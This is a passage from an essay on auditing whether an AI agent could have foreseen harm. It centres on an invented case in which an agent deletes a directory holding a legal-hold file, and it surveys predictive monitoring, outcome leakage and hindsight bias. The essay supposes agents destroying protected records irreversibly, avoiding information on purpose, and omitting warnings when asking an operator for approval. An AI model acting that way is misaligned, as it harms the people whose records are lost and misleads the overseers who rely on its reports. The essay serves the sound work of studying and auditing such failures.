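In all these tests, a question directs the model to the fact, whereas nothing directed the agent in the invented case to HOLD.txt. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) describes a closer test, in which models had to find sequences in word lists of about 128,000 tokens. One version asked for any sequence that met certain conditions, and another asked for all of them. Only one such sequence existed, so the answer was the same, but most models did much worse when asked for all, while Claude Opus 4.6 did much better. An agent that must rule out every reason not to delete a directory has a task more like finding all the sequences.

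The extra text can lower accuracy even when it isn't very long. In the simulated household scenes of *SafetyALFRED* (2026), Qwen 2.5 72B's accuracy at identifying hazards fell from 60.8% to 44.4% when the prompt also described the wider task.

An auditor should suspect that a fact was present but easy to miss if it appears once in a long output and the agent never mentions it. To check, the auditor can show the agent's model the directory listing alone and ask what it would look at before deleting the directory, then ask the same question with the full context. If the model picks out HOLD.txt only when shown the listing alone, the rest of the context probably distracted it. If the model doesn't pick out the file either time, the name may not have been much of a warning. This test adapts Du and colleagues' comparison, and nobody has tried it in an audit.

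An agent isn't necessarily excused for missing a fact because it was buried in a long context. Menlove's limited intelligence did not excuse him for building a dangerous haystack, and an administrator who loses track of a long log is expected to take notes. But reporting only that the name was "in context" makes the warning seem more obvious than it was, so the auditor should also report where the name appeared and how much text surrounded it.

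Sometimes a warning emerges only when facts are combined. Suppose there were no HOLD.txt in the invented case. At step 5 the agent reads a ticket stating that the company must keep its 2019 invoices, and at step 14 the listing shows a folder called inv_2019. A method that checks each piece of the record separately will miss the connection if the two entries fall in different pieces. Joren and colleagues used such a method with a model that could read only 1,600 tokens at a time, and counted a context as sufficient if any one piece was sufficient.

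Scattered facts may be enough to foresee an outcome only when combined, so the auditor should test them together as well as separately. Placing them side by side makes them easier to connect than they were for the agent, so the auditor should also report how many steps separated them and how many inferences the agent had to make.

### Wilful blindness

If the agent could easily have learned a fact and did not, it may have been careless or it may have deliberately avoided finding out. The US Supreme Court distinguished carelessness from deliberate avoidance in Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, copied a deep fryer made by the French company SEB. It bought its sample in Hong Kong, so the fryer had no US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired an attorney to check for patents but did not tell him the design was a copy. The attorney missed SEB's patent, and Pentalpha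 supplied its fryers for sale under a US retailer's brand.

The Supreme Court held that Pentalpha had to know that the sales it encouraged infringed a patent, but that wilful blindness could satisfy this requirement. A wilfully blind defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take "deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact". A lower court had accepted "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk", but the Supreme Court rejected that standard because a known risk may fall short of a high probability and indifference requires no active effort. A reckless defendant merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and a negligent one should have known of it but did not.

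Pentalpha still lost. Its president, John Sham, was an inventor on many US patents and knew that products for overseas markets usually lack US patent markings. The Court could think of no reason for withholding information from the attorney except to be able to deny knowledge later.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement*, this was the first time the Court had applied the criminal doctrine of wilful blindness to a civil patent case. The case was not about negligence, so an auditor can use its test only by analogy.

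In the invented case, the clearest evidence of belief would be the agent's written reasoning that HOLD.txt probably protects the directory. Its conduct could also be evidence, as it was with Sham. If the agent had stopped at a similar file earlier in the task and asked for permission, that would suggest it understood what such files mean.

Evidence of avoidance would have to show that the agent did something to avoid the information, such as running a command that read every text file in the directory except HOLD.txt. The agent might also have asked the operator to approve deleting "old snapshots" without mentioning the file, much as Pentalpha withheld information from its attorney. Models often drop warnings from summaries, so that omission could be innocent, and the auditor would still need evidence of what the agent believed.

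An unopened file satisfies neither part of the test. Agents list far more files than they open, and they usually leave a file closed because nothing drew their attention to it.

Justice Anthony Kennedy objected in dissent that wilful blindness is not knowledge. A person can think a fact highly probable and still conclude it is false, and may have better or worse reasons for not finding out. An agent might likewise reason that HOLD.txt looks like a legal notice but is probably out of date. The auditor should therefore report wilful blindness separately from actual foresight and quote the agent's reasoning.

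### How easily the agent could have found out

Constructive knowledge depends heavily on the cost of checking. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes a way to measure this for companies that use AI to search their own data. Each method of answering a question gets a score between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − ε) / (1 + T/τ)

Here T is the expected time or other cost of getting the answer, τ is a reference value for that cost, and ε is the total error rate. If mistakes in finding, generating and verifying the answer are independent, then

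ε = 1 − (1 − ε_find)(1 − ε_generate)(1 − ε_verify)

The company's score for a fact is the score of its best available method. Perrier infers constructive knowledge if this score reaches a threshold, even if nobody used the method. Actual knowledge requires the company to have run a method that scores highly enough. Wilful blindness requires a method that scores close to 1 and evidence that the company deliberately avoided using it.

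Perrier illustrates the formula with two imaginary companies searching the same 62 documents. LegacyCorp searches by keyword, while ModernCorp searches by meaning and has a language model check the results. The question about constructive knowledge concerned hiring bias, which the relevant documents described indirectly. LegacyCorp's search missed those documents, and the company scored 0. ModernCorp answered correctly in a simulated 2.09 seconds and scored 0.83, above the threshold of 0.7. Its score fell below the threshold when the language model's error rate exceeded about 15%.

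Each error in the main simulation was either 0 or 1, and the times were assumptions, so the simulation demonstrates the formula but doesn't test whether it matches anyone's judgement of what a company should know. The reference time, which the scores imply was about 10 seconds, also has a large effect. On another question, LegacyCorp found the right answer in 5.9 seconds but scored 0.63, below the threshold. It would have scored 0.91 with a reference time of one minute.

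The same problem arises for agents. Suppose that in the invented case, reading HOLD.txt takes one second with a 2% chance of misunderstanding it, and asking the operator takes five minutes with a 1% chance of error. With a reference time of one minute, reading the file scores 0.96 and asking scores 0.17, even though asking was the better choice under the Hand formula in the earlier calculation. Raising the reference time to an hour increases the score for asking to 0.91. The auditor should therefore use a longer reference time for more serious harms, and set it before calculating any scores.

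Seconds are also a poor measure of what it takes an agent to get information, so the auditor should include computing charges, interruptions to people and the work the agent gives up. In the experimental design of *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), an agent can pay a fee, for example 0.10, to learn which option in another case is unsafe, but it then loses the chance to answer its own case.

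An audit should count only what the agent could do at the decision point with its existing tools and permissions. Perrier would hold a bank responsible for failing to build a fraud-detection system that its competitors had, but whoever deployed an agent is responsible for the tools it lacks. Existing tools may also be less useful late in a task. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) found that four open models often gave up or gave uncertain wrong answers long before their contexts were full. The auditor should therefore measure the agent's error rate at a similar point in a similar task.

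Perrier recommends using a cautious upper bound on the error rate instead of the measured rate. The two can differ considerably in small tests. Joren and colleagues' best model was wrong on 7% of 115 examples, but Perrier's bound allows a true error rate of up to about 18% at 95% confidence.

A more basic change is to require the auditor to point to something in the agent's context that would have prompted the check. The score measures how easily a question can be answered, and every readable file on a server scores about the same. Without this requirement, the agent in the invented case would have constructive knowledge of every file it could have opened, including thousands it had no reason to suspect.

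Even then, a duty to inquire can become unlimited, because almost anything can prompt a question. A high false-alarm rate is the sign that this has happened. This rate is the share of comparable harmless cases in which a test also classifies harm as foreseeable. Models can raise false alarms too. In *SafetyALFRED*, nearly all of them identified hazards in more than half of the hazard-free scenes.

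The remedy is to count the cost of every check the same rule would require. Suppose the invented directory had contained 300 files with names like HOLD or KEEP, and the expected loss from deleting them all was $100. Reading them all at one cent each would cost $3, so the agent should have done it. Asking the operator about each file at $20 a question would cost $6,000, so the agent should have asked only if reading the files left serious doubts about a few of them.

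## Asking a stronger model whether the harm was predictable

An information check shows which facts the agent had or could have obtained, but not whether anyone could have predicted the harm from them. To test this, the auditor can give the same material to a reference model and use its predictions as the standard for what the agent could have foreseen.

The proposed protocol has five steps:

1. Cut the action record at the decision point, so that the reference model doesn't see the outcome.
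2. Give the reference model the exact input that the agent's model had at that step, and nothing more.
3. Ask an open question: what could go wrong if the agent goes ahead?
4. After saving the answers, ask how likely the specific harm is, using the description written down in advance.
5. Repeat both questions in fresh sessions, and do the same for matched harmless cases.

In the invented case, the record stops at step 21, just before the deletion. The reference model gets the operator's request, the listing that includes HOLD.txt and the agent's reasoning about disk space. It doesn't get the text of the notice, because the agent never opened the file. If the reference model asks to read HOLD.txt, the auditor notes the request but doesn't grant it. The request suggests that the listing gave a reason to look further. This is a weaker finding than a finding that the loss was predictable, so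 the auditor should count it separately.

There are reasons both for and against showing the reference model the agent's earlier reasoning. The agent had it, so leaving it out would give the reference model a different starting point. But in the invented case the reasoning is all about disk space, and a model that reads several steps of it may focus on disk space too. The auditor can run the test with and without it. If the reference model predicts the loss only without the reasoning, the agent's narrow focus probably contributed to the mistake. That doesn't excuse the agent, because it produced the reasoning itself.

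A grader who doesn't know which record each answer came from should decide whether it names the harm, using a rule written in advance. In the invented case, an answer counts only if it warns that somebody may have a reason to keep these files and could lose them for good. "Deletion is irreversible" shouldn't count, because it is true of nearly every deletion.

The harmless cases should resemble the audited one in ways that were visible beforehand, such as the directory's size and age and the wording of the request. The auditor shouldn't pick only directories that look safe, because that would make the false-alarm rate look too low. They also shouldn't pick only directories with a file like HOLD.txt, because a warning may have been sensible even if the deletion turned out harmless by luck. A random sample of comparable deletions avoids both problems, and the auditor can report how many of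 the directories contained a similar warning sign.

### Why the open question comes first

Naming the harm in the question gives the reference model substantial help that the agent did not have. In the invented case, a model asked only "what could go wrong?" has to pick one file name out of a listing, connect it with legal holds and realise that the planned command would delete the protected files. If the question is "could this destroy records under a legal hold?", the model only has to find something in the record that fits, and after a harm has occurred, something nearly always does.

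The wording of a question can also reveal what answer the questioner expects. Arbel (2025) faced this problem in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, which uses language models to simulate people's legal judgements. If a prompt implies that two situations deserve different verdicts, a model may give different verdicts even if it would otherwise have given the same one. If it sees both situations together, it may adjust its answers to look consistent. Arbel therefore used thousands of separate sessions with no shared memory and randomly assigned the versions of each scenario to them.

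An auditor should likewise give the model only one record and one question per session, so that it never sees the harmful and harmless deletions side by side. The auditor should also ask about decoys, which are plausible harms that didn't happen. In the invented case, the actual harm is the permanent loss of files somebody needed, and the decoys might be the failure of a program that uses the directory and the disk filling up again within a week. If the model rates all three as likely, its answer about the files is little evidence that their loss was predictable.

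Even the open question gives the stronger model a hint that the agent didn't have, because nobody asked the agent what could go wrong. The harmless cases partly correct for this because the model gets the same hint there.

### Interpreting the invented result

Suppose the reference model in the invented case is the best model in deployment when the deletion happened. The auditor runs it 20 times on the audited record with the open question, and it names the loss in 16 runs. The auditor also runs it once on each of 20 matched harmless deletions, and it names the same kind of loss in 6 of them.

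Both samples are small, so the auditor should put a range around each result. The Wilson interval is a standard way to do this for a proportion. For an observed share p in n trials, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For the invented record, p is 0.8 and n is 20, which gives 0.75 ± 0.17, or about 58% to 92%. For the harmless deletions, p is 0.3, and the interval is about 15% to 52%.

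The two intervals don't overlap, but they measure different things. The 20 runs on the audited record are repeated answers from one model about one directory, so their interval covers only how consistently the model names the loss there. With 2,000 runs the auditor could estimate that share almost exactly, but would still have only one harmful case. The interval doesn't show how often the model would name the loss in other harmful deletions, or whether rewording the question would change the result. The 20 harmless deletions are separate cases, so their interval does describe the false-alarm rate for deletions of that kind.

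Repeated runs on the harmless side don't replace new cases either. If each of k cases gets m runs, the number of independent cases that would carry the same information is

km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between cases. Suppose the auditor in the invented case had tested only 5 harmless directories, 20 times each, and ρ was 0.5. Those 100 runs would give about as much information as 9.5 independent cases, less than half as much as testing 20 directories once each.

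The comparison is fairer if the auditor also tests each harmless deletion 20 times and ranks the audited record among them. Suppose that in the invented case, 2 of the 20 harmless deletions also drew a warning in 16 or more runs. The audited record would then tie with or rank just below those two in a group of 21, which is suggestive but not exceptional.

The share of runs that mention the loss, 16 of 20 in the invented case, measures how readily the model notices the danger, not the chance of loss. The model might mention the loss in most runs and still put its probability at 2%, rather than 80%, because a careful adviser mentions unlikely dangers if they are serious. The threshold for predictability applies to this probability, which comes from the specific question.

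A warning from the reference model may raise the probability of harm only a little. If the model's output in the invented case mentioned the loss for 80% of harmful deletions and 30% of harmless ones, a warning would multiply the odds of harm by 80/30, or about 2.7. At the ordinary rate of one loss in 10,000 deletions, that raises the probability from 0.01% to about 0.03%. The 80% comes from a single record, so the auditor would need other deletions known to have caused losses to estimate the real figure.

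### Predicting harm from partial records

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) directly tests one part of this protocol, predicting how a record will end from its early steps, which it calls predictive monitoring. It uses 1,000 synthetic records of 5 to 10 steps from academia, law, cybersecurity, politics and daily life. The two records in each pair share the same task, but one has a hidden unethical aim.

In a university admissions example, the steps include publishing the criteria, revising the weights in the scoring rubric and discussing which applicants suit which faculty members. Each step looks proper, but together they prepare for pre-selecting applicants tied to particular faculty. The researchers cut off such records before the first openly unethical step and ask a model whether the sequence will end in an unethical act.

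The researchers score the answers by F1, which combines the share of warnings that are right with the share of unethical records that are flagged, and has a maximum of 1. People averaged 0.907, though that excludes annotators who scored below 0.3. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.815, and Gemma3-27B, a much smaller open model from Google, scored 0.839. Newer models may do better. All these scores are for records that include the whole run-up to the unethical act. With only the first 40% of the run-up, Gemma's score on the cybersecurity records fell from 0.890 to 0.166. An audit's result could depend just as heavily on where the auditor cuts the record.

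Specialised safety filters did badly. Three versions of Qwen3Guard, which classifies prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, averaged between 0.18 and 0.26. An auditor who used such a filter as the reference model would probably learn only that nothing openly harmful had happened yet.

At the other extreme, a model can score respectably by warning about everything. Half of the records are unethical, so a model that always warns catches all of them and is right half the time. Its F1 is

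2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.667

The smallest Qwen3 model and Gemma3-4B both averaged exactly this score, which is higher than the 0.613 of GPT-4o, an older but much more capable model. An auditor therefore can't draw conclusions from a high rate of warnings without also checking the harmless cases.

When harm is rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of warnings. *PreAct-Bench* also estimates how the models would perform if only 8% of records were unethical, a figure borrowed from the share of user queries that are malicious. Gemma3-27B would miss 14% of the unethical records, but only 35% of its warnings would be right, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 14%. GPT-5.4 would miss 31%, but all of its warnings would be right. None of the seven models in the paper's main comparison met its lenient standard of missing at most 25% of unethical records and being right in at least 70%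 of warnings.

In an audit, a warning from a model like GPT-5.4 would be strong evidence that the harm was predictable, but the absence of a warning would be only weak evidence that it wasn't. A model like Gemma would be more informative when it gave no warning. The auditor should therefore measure how often a reference model gives false warnings and how often it misses real harms before deciding how much weight to give its answers.

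The benchmark's results also support asking a model for a probability directly instead of inferring it from repeated runs. The researchers sampled 10 predictions for each record and converted the share of warnings into a rating from 0 to 5. Most models gave extreme ratings, while people's ratings were spread fairly evenly across the scale. For all seven models in the paper's table, asking for a rating directly gave results closer to the human ratings, although the researchers concluded that the sampling method works better.

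Letting a model reason at length before it answers isn't a safe default either, since it lowered Qwen3-30B's average score from 0.796 to 0.588. In the missed cases, the models often judged each step in isolation or trusted anything that looked like formal procedure. But reasoning also brought the Qwen models' likelihood ratings closer to people's. An auditor should try both settings on cases with known outcomes and commit to one before testing the audited record.

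This evidence applies only partly to the invented case, where the agent had no hidden aim. GPT-5-mini wrote the records around a hidden aim, and steps that serve an aim may form a pattern that accidents lack. A closer test would use real records of routine work, including some that ended in unintended losses.

### Whose foresight sets the standard

The result can depend on which reference model the auditor chooses. One option is a peer of the agent, meaning a model of similar ability and age. If a peer predicts the harm, it is hard to argue that the agent could not have. But an auditor who used only peers would excuse any mistake that all of them make.

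Courts have refused to treat common practice as conclusive proof of reasonable care. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), tugs without working radios missed storm warnings and lost the barges they were towing. The court held the owner liable even though few tug owners had installed radios at the time. In a passage Arbel quotes, Judge Hand wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but "strictly it is never its measure".

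The best model deployed at the time is closer to the radio that the tugs should have carried. It shows what the technology could do when the harm occurred, but it may have been too slow or expensive for the job. A company that uses a cheap model to clear disk space isn't necessarily careless, and the Hand formula can be used to judge whether the better model was worth its price. If only the better model predicts the harm, the fault may lie with whoever chose the agent.

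Auditors will often find it easiest to use the best model available now, especially if developers have withdrawn the older ones. But this holds the agent to a standard that nobody could have met when the agent acted. The newer model may also have read about the incident in training, which is a form of outcome leakage.

The auditor can test several models of increasing capability and report the weakest one that foresaw the harm, so that the result doesn't depend on the choice of a single model. A model should count as having foreseen the harm only if it named that harm more often on the audited record than on the harmless cases, by a margin set in advance. The table gives results for such a series of models in the invented case.

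| Model | Runs on the invented record that name the loss | Invented harmless deletions in which it names the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Peer of the agent | 5 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Best model deployed at the time | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Best model available now | 19 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

The small model in the invented series predicts the loss in nearly every run, but it also predicts a loss for harmless deletions, so its predictions don't count as foresight. The peer model's two results are too close to distinguish. The weakest model that foresaw the loss is therefore the best model deployed at the time.

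From this, the auditor in the invented case could report that the loss was predictable with the technology of the day, but not that the agent could have predicted it. A far stronger model may connect facts that the agent's model could not have connected in any number of attempts. Limited ability is not always a defence, as in the case of Menlove's haystack, so the agent may still have fallen short of an objective standard. But readers should know how much weaker the agent was than the weakest model that succeeded.

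### Capability and judgement

The series assumes that more capable models are better at foreseeing harm, which is not always true. In *PreAct-Bench*, Gemma3-27B beat GPT-5.4, and OpenAI's open model with 20 billion parameters slightly beat the one with 120 billion.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives more reason for doubt, though it studied a different kind of judgement. It tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

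Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near the 50% expected from guessing, though both were among the best models at working as agents. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. The margin of error was about 10 points either way, so the test can't reliably rank them.

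The test itself may partly explain the low scores. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how well each one answered it. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to give a considered opinion.

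Choosing between research proposals also differs a lot from predicting the consequences of a deletion, so a reference model's score on this test would be weak evidence about whether to trust it in an audit.

A better basis for ranking the models is how well they predict harm in records similar to the audited one. An auditor can collect old deletions and find out which ones destroyed something that people needed. Tests of research judgement, by contrast, often have to treat expert opinion as the right answer. Baig and colleagues used researchers' preferences, and *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labelled 1,099 machine-learning proposals with peer reviewers' scores for soundness. If a stronger model does worse than a weaker one on the old deletions, the auditor should rank the series by these results instead of general capability. If a weaker model succeeds where several stronger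 ones fail, the auditor should report the whole series, because the one success may be luck.

### Models as judges of reasonableness

An auditor could directly ask the reference model the legal question of whether a reasonable agent should have foreseen the harm. Two studies suggest that models answer such questions much as people do, but with differences that matter to an audit.

Arbel repeated three published studies of how ordinary people judge negligence, consent and contracts, using nearly 10,000 decisions simulated by models. The models reproduced some patterns that differ from legal textbooks. Like the human participants, they judged negligence more by whether behaviour was common than by whether its benefits outweighed its costs. They were better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much each one matters.

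A model with this tendency might excuse the agent in the invented case because agents often leave files unopened. A jury might do the same, so the model's answer could predict a verdict well. But it would not show whether the loss was predictable or whether reading the file was worth a second of the agent's time.

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models for reasonable quantities in 25 legal situations, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a home. They asked each model each question 20 times and compared the answers with those of about 250 people. The models and the people gave broadly similar typical answers, but the models' answers varied much less. Almost all the models answered 24 hours for the landlord's notice, as if the law had set a fixed rule.

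The models' answers also tended to favour governments and companies. Their median answer for the share of profits that a carmaker should spend on extra safety features was 5%, compared with 15% for people. They also gave a lower estimate of future harm, putting the chance that a company found liable for pollution would pollute again at 30%, compared with 50% for people. If the same tendency affected an audit, the reference model might underestimate risks created by a company, including the one that deployed the agent.

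Patel and colleagues caution that their questions gave little context and weren't designed to detect this bias. Their models also date from 2024 and 2025. Still, it seems wiser to use the reference model only for predictions and let people decide what a reasonable agent should have done about them.

### Blind spots, leniency and silence

The uniform answers about landlords are also a reason not to treat several models' answers as independent evidence. Patel and colleagues suggest that models may converge because they learn from overlapping data by similar methods. In the invented case, reference models from five developers might all overlook HOLD.txt because such files rarely appear in any of their training data. Their shared failure to mention the file would then be little stronger evidence that the harm was unpredictable than a single model's failure.

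An auditor can check for blind spots that the models share by giving the same cut record to a person who has the right experience and doesn't know the outcome. In the invented case, a records manager might notice the file at once. The auditor can also plant similar hazards, in this case legal holds, in copies of harmless records. If all the models miss most of the planted holds, their failure to flag the real one doesn't show that the harm was unpredictable.

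A reference model may also be lenient towards an agent built on a related model. It may accept steps it would have taken itself, or treat reasoning in a familiar style as sound. None of the studies here measured this in audits, but *PreAct-Bench* sensibly guarded against a similar problem. It left GPT-5-mini out of its ranking because that model had written the records, even though its average score of 0.852 was the highest of any model.

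If the related model warns less often than an unrelated one, it may be lenient or simply less alert. To tell which, the auditor needs records from relatives of both models. Suppose that in a variant of the invented case, model A names the loss in 8 of 20 runs on its relative's record, and model B does so in 16. If A also names fewer losses than B on the record of B's relative, A is probably just less alert. If A names more, each model seems to be lenient toward its own relative. The auditor should repeat the comparison on several records, because with only one from each side, the difference could come from the records themselves.

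Finally, some harms will be beyond the reference model too. Suppose the auditor in the invented case thought at first that the loss was as likely as not to have been foreseeable. Suppose also that the reference model misses 31% of foreseeable harms and never gives a false warning, as GPT-5.4's results would suggest if they carried over. If the model stays silent, the chance that the loss was foreseeable falls to

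0.5 × 0.31 / (0.5 × 0.31 + 0.5) = 24%

That is lower than before but well above zero. Even twenty runs that failed to mention the harm would not reduce it much further if they all missed it for the same reason. Unless the reference model has reliably caught similar harms before, the auditor should report that the tests did not show the loss to be foreseeable, not that the loss was unforeseeable.

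## Keeping knowledge of the outcome out of the answer

A reference model's prediction is evidence of what was foreseeable only if the model had no information about what happened. The auditor may have revealed the outcome in the question or through the way they prepared the record. The model's training data may also have included an account of the incident, such as a news story or a court filing. Both are forms of outcome leakage, in which information about what happened influences a judgement of what was predictable.

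People make the same error, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Baruch Fischhoff (1975) found that people who had been told the outcome of an event judged that outcome to have been more likely than other people did. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested this in judgements of negligence. Some participants decided whether a city should take precautions against a flood. Others learned that the flood had happened and decided whether the city had been negligent not to take them. Three quarters of the first group thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the precautions, but most of the second group found the city negligent.

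*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) cites research in which hindsight bias persisted even when people were told to overcome it or had an incentive to act as if they didn't know the outcome. An auditor can't make a juror forget the outcome, but can often avoid the problem by using a model that never learned it.

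### Outcomes learned in training

Researchers like to test models' forecasting on past events because the answers are already available. But a recent model may have read those answers in training, so some researchers tell it to use only information from before a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this instruction on nine models, using about 470 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 of the questions had resolved before every model's knowledge cutoff, and the rest resolved after every cutoff. The date in the instruction was January 1, 2023, when none of the questions had resolved.

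Li and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p, and y is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

(p − y)²

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Without the instruction, the models did much better on the older questions. The instruction would have removed this advantage if the models had been able to set aside what they had learned, but it removed only 48% of it.

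Human forecasters scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, which suggests that the two sets were about equally difficult. Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions, which had resolved in the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data extended to around the end of that year, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September 2024, scored 0.204. These are about the scores a forecaster would get by always giving the actual outcome a probability of 63% and 55%, respectively. On questions that neither model could have seen, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1, so greater ability doesn't explain its lead on the 2024 questions.

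Some of DeepSeek's advantage may have come from later background news rather than the answers. That would be just as much of a problem in an audit, because the agent didn't have the later news either.

The instruction removed 91% of the advantage on business questions but only 33% on politics, perhaps because models learn widely reported events more thoroughly. In the invented case, a model might learn little about a loss that appeared only in one court filing. An incident that attracted public attention, like the deletion of Summer Yue's emails, is riskier because a model trained since then may have learned that agents can lose instructions during compaction, even if it can't recall whose inbox was involved.

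Li and colleagues found that checking a model's written reasoning for references to later events doesn't work as a way to detect leakage. Among models trained specifically to reason, 98.8% of the written reasoning contained no such reference, compared with 98.2% for the other models. Yet after the instruction, the reasoning models had the larger remaining advantage on the older questions, 0.097 points compared with 0.067.

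In one example, a Gemini model was asked to forecast whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. In its reasoning, the model cited historical conflicts and suggested 10–20% as a starting point, but it then forecast 4%, and there was no ceasefire. A careful forecaster might also have gone below the starting point, so this example alone doesn't prove that knowledge of the outcome leaked into the forecast. But it shows why we can't rule out leakage just because the reasoning mentions only old facts.

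Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* that the instruction "Use only information available before" a date led to less leakage than "Assume today is" that date. Putting the instruction before the question also worked better than putting it afterwards. They trained two small models to criticise answers that used later information, which reduced leakage by 42 and 38 percentage points. But they measured leakage by what appeared in the answers, so they could miss a case where knowledge of the outcome shifted a model's probability from 2% to 6%.

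### How dates bring back the outcome

Removing the date from a record might seem to solve the problem. Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, tested how dates affect 15 models' predictions. The models received monthly snapshots of US economic data and proposed eight trading hypotheses for each. Jia presented the data in four ways:

- with the date and other context that could identify the period
- with the date but without the other context
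- with neither
- with a false date, shifted by 66 months

Jia then compared how often the models predicted falls in crisis months, such as those from September 2008 to February 2009, and in calm years. Adding the date would make no difference to models that relied only on the data, but it made all six of the 2026 models in the test significantly more pessimistic about crisis months relative to calm years. It had the same effect on four of the five 2025 models, but on none of the three 2024 models for which Jia could measure the effect.

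When Jia put a false crisis date on data from a calm month, many models became pessimistic, which showed that they were using their memory of the period. The effect was largest for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose gap between crisis and calm months was 49.5 percentage points wider when Jia sorted the months by their false dates than by their true ones.

Removing only the date can leave other clues. For GPT-5.4-mini, the date widened the gap by 14.4 points, and the other identifying context added 19.4. In an agent's record, such clues might include a software version, an employee's name or a project title. Jia notes that even thorough masking only removes what triggers the model's knowledge, which remains in the model.

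### Measuring what the model knows

Developers usually publish a knowledge cutoff, but Jia found that it may not match the model's behaviour. For each month, Jia gave a model only the date and asked what had happened next, with "unknown" as a possible answer. Jia defined the effective cutoff as the last month for which the model claimed to know the answer more than 10% of the time. Seven models had both a measurable effective cutoff and an official one. The effective cutoff was three to eight months earlier than the official one for five models, the same for one and a month later for one.

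A model that answers questions about the economy in a given month poorly may still have been trained on a detailed account of one incident, so an early effective cutoff doesn't prove that the model lacks information about the outcome. It is safer to require both the stated and the effective cutoff to precede the incident. An early effective cutoff can also make a harm seem less predictable than it was, because the model may lack information about a danger that was already public at the decision point. The auditor should supply any such information that the agent had.

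To check for knowledge of a particular incident, the auditor can adapt a test from *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025). In one example, a model had to answer "up", "down" or "unknown" for the change in Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter of 2020, without any financial information. The sum of the probabilities of "up" and "down" measures the model's confidence that it knows the outcome. The model gave "up" a probability of about 97%, and spending did rise.

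In the invented case, the auditor could give a fresh copy of the reference model only the company's name and the month, then ask whether the company had lost important records. The auditor should ask the same question about companies that had no such loss, because the model may be guessing. Jia could not define an effective cutoff for three small models because they kept giving answers that were right no more often than chance.

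Whether a model recalls an outcome doesn't reliably show whether that knowledge influences its forecasts. Llama 3.1 70B recalled outcomes up to its stated cutoff, but adding the date had no measurable effect on its predictions. Li and colleagues' results suggest that knowledge can also influence a forecast without appearing in the reasoning. An auditor should look for another model if this one recalls the incident, but a failure to recall it doesn't prove that the model is ignorant of it.

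Jia's full test cost between $19 and $30 for two mid-priced models, which is small compared with the cost of most investigations. But the results can change with how a provider runs the model. When Jia ran the same Qwen model at a different numerical precision, the measured effect of the date fell from 19.3 points to 5.6, so the auditor should test the version and settings they will use in the audit.

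### Outcomes in the question

Sometimes the model has the outcome only because the auditor mentioned it. Asking the model to imagine that it hadn't been told may not be enough. Christian and Mazor tested such requests with 65 scenarios in which a model had to make a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared the model's answers when the prompt included the person's race and gender with its answers when the prompt left them out, which showed exactly what it would have decided without that information.

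They measured the difference in logits, where a logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". A difference of 1.34 logits turns a 50% chance of "yes" into 79%, and a difference of 5.46 turns it into 99.6%. The table gives the average distance from the truly blinded answers.

| Request to the model | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No special request | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
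| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Consider only a version without them, in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Every request moved the answers further from the blinded ones, and asking the models to imagine not knowing moved them furthest. Some requests reduced the average advantage of particular groups, but they also changed individual decisions in ways that actually not knowing would not have. Removing the information from a rewritten scenario didn't help much if the original was still in the conversation.

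The successful method was to query a fresh copy of the model that had never seen the information. Its answer is the true comparison because the copy doesn't have to imagine not knowing the information. When the original model received that answer, it mostly adopted it and ended up much closer to the decisions it made when blinded to the information.

The models were less reliable at setting up the comparison themselves. When they were given a tool for querying a fresh copy and asked to answer as if they didn't know, Qwen used the tool 8% of the time and GPT-4.1 used it 35% of the time. Their queries sometimes included pronouns that revealed the person's gender, or omitted the question. In an audit, a person or a fixed program should therefore prepare the blinded record. The auditor should also use the blinded copy's answer without asking an informed model to approve it.

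### When a model overcorrects

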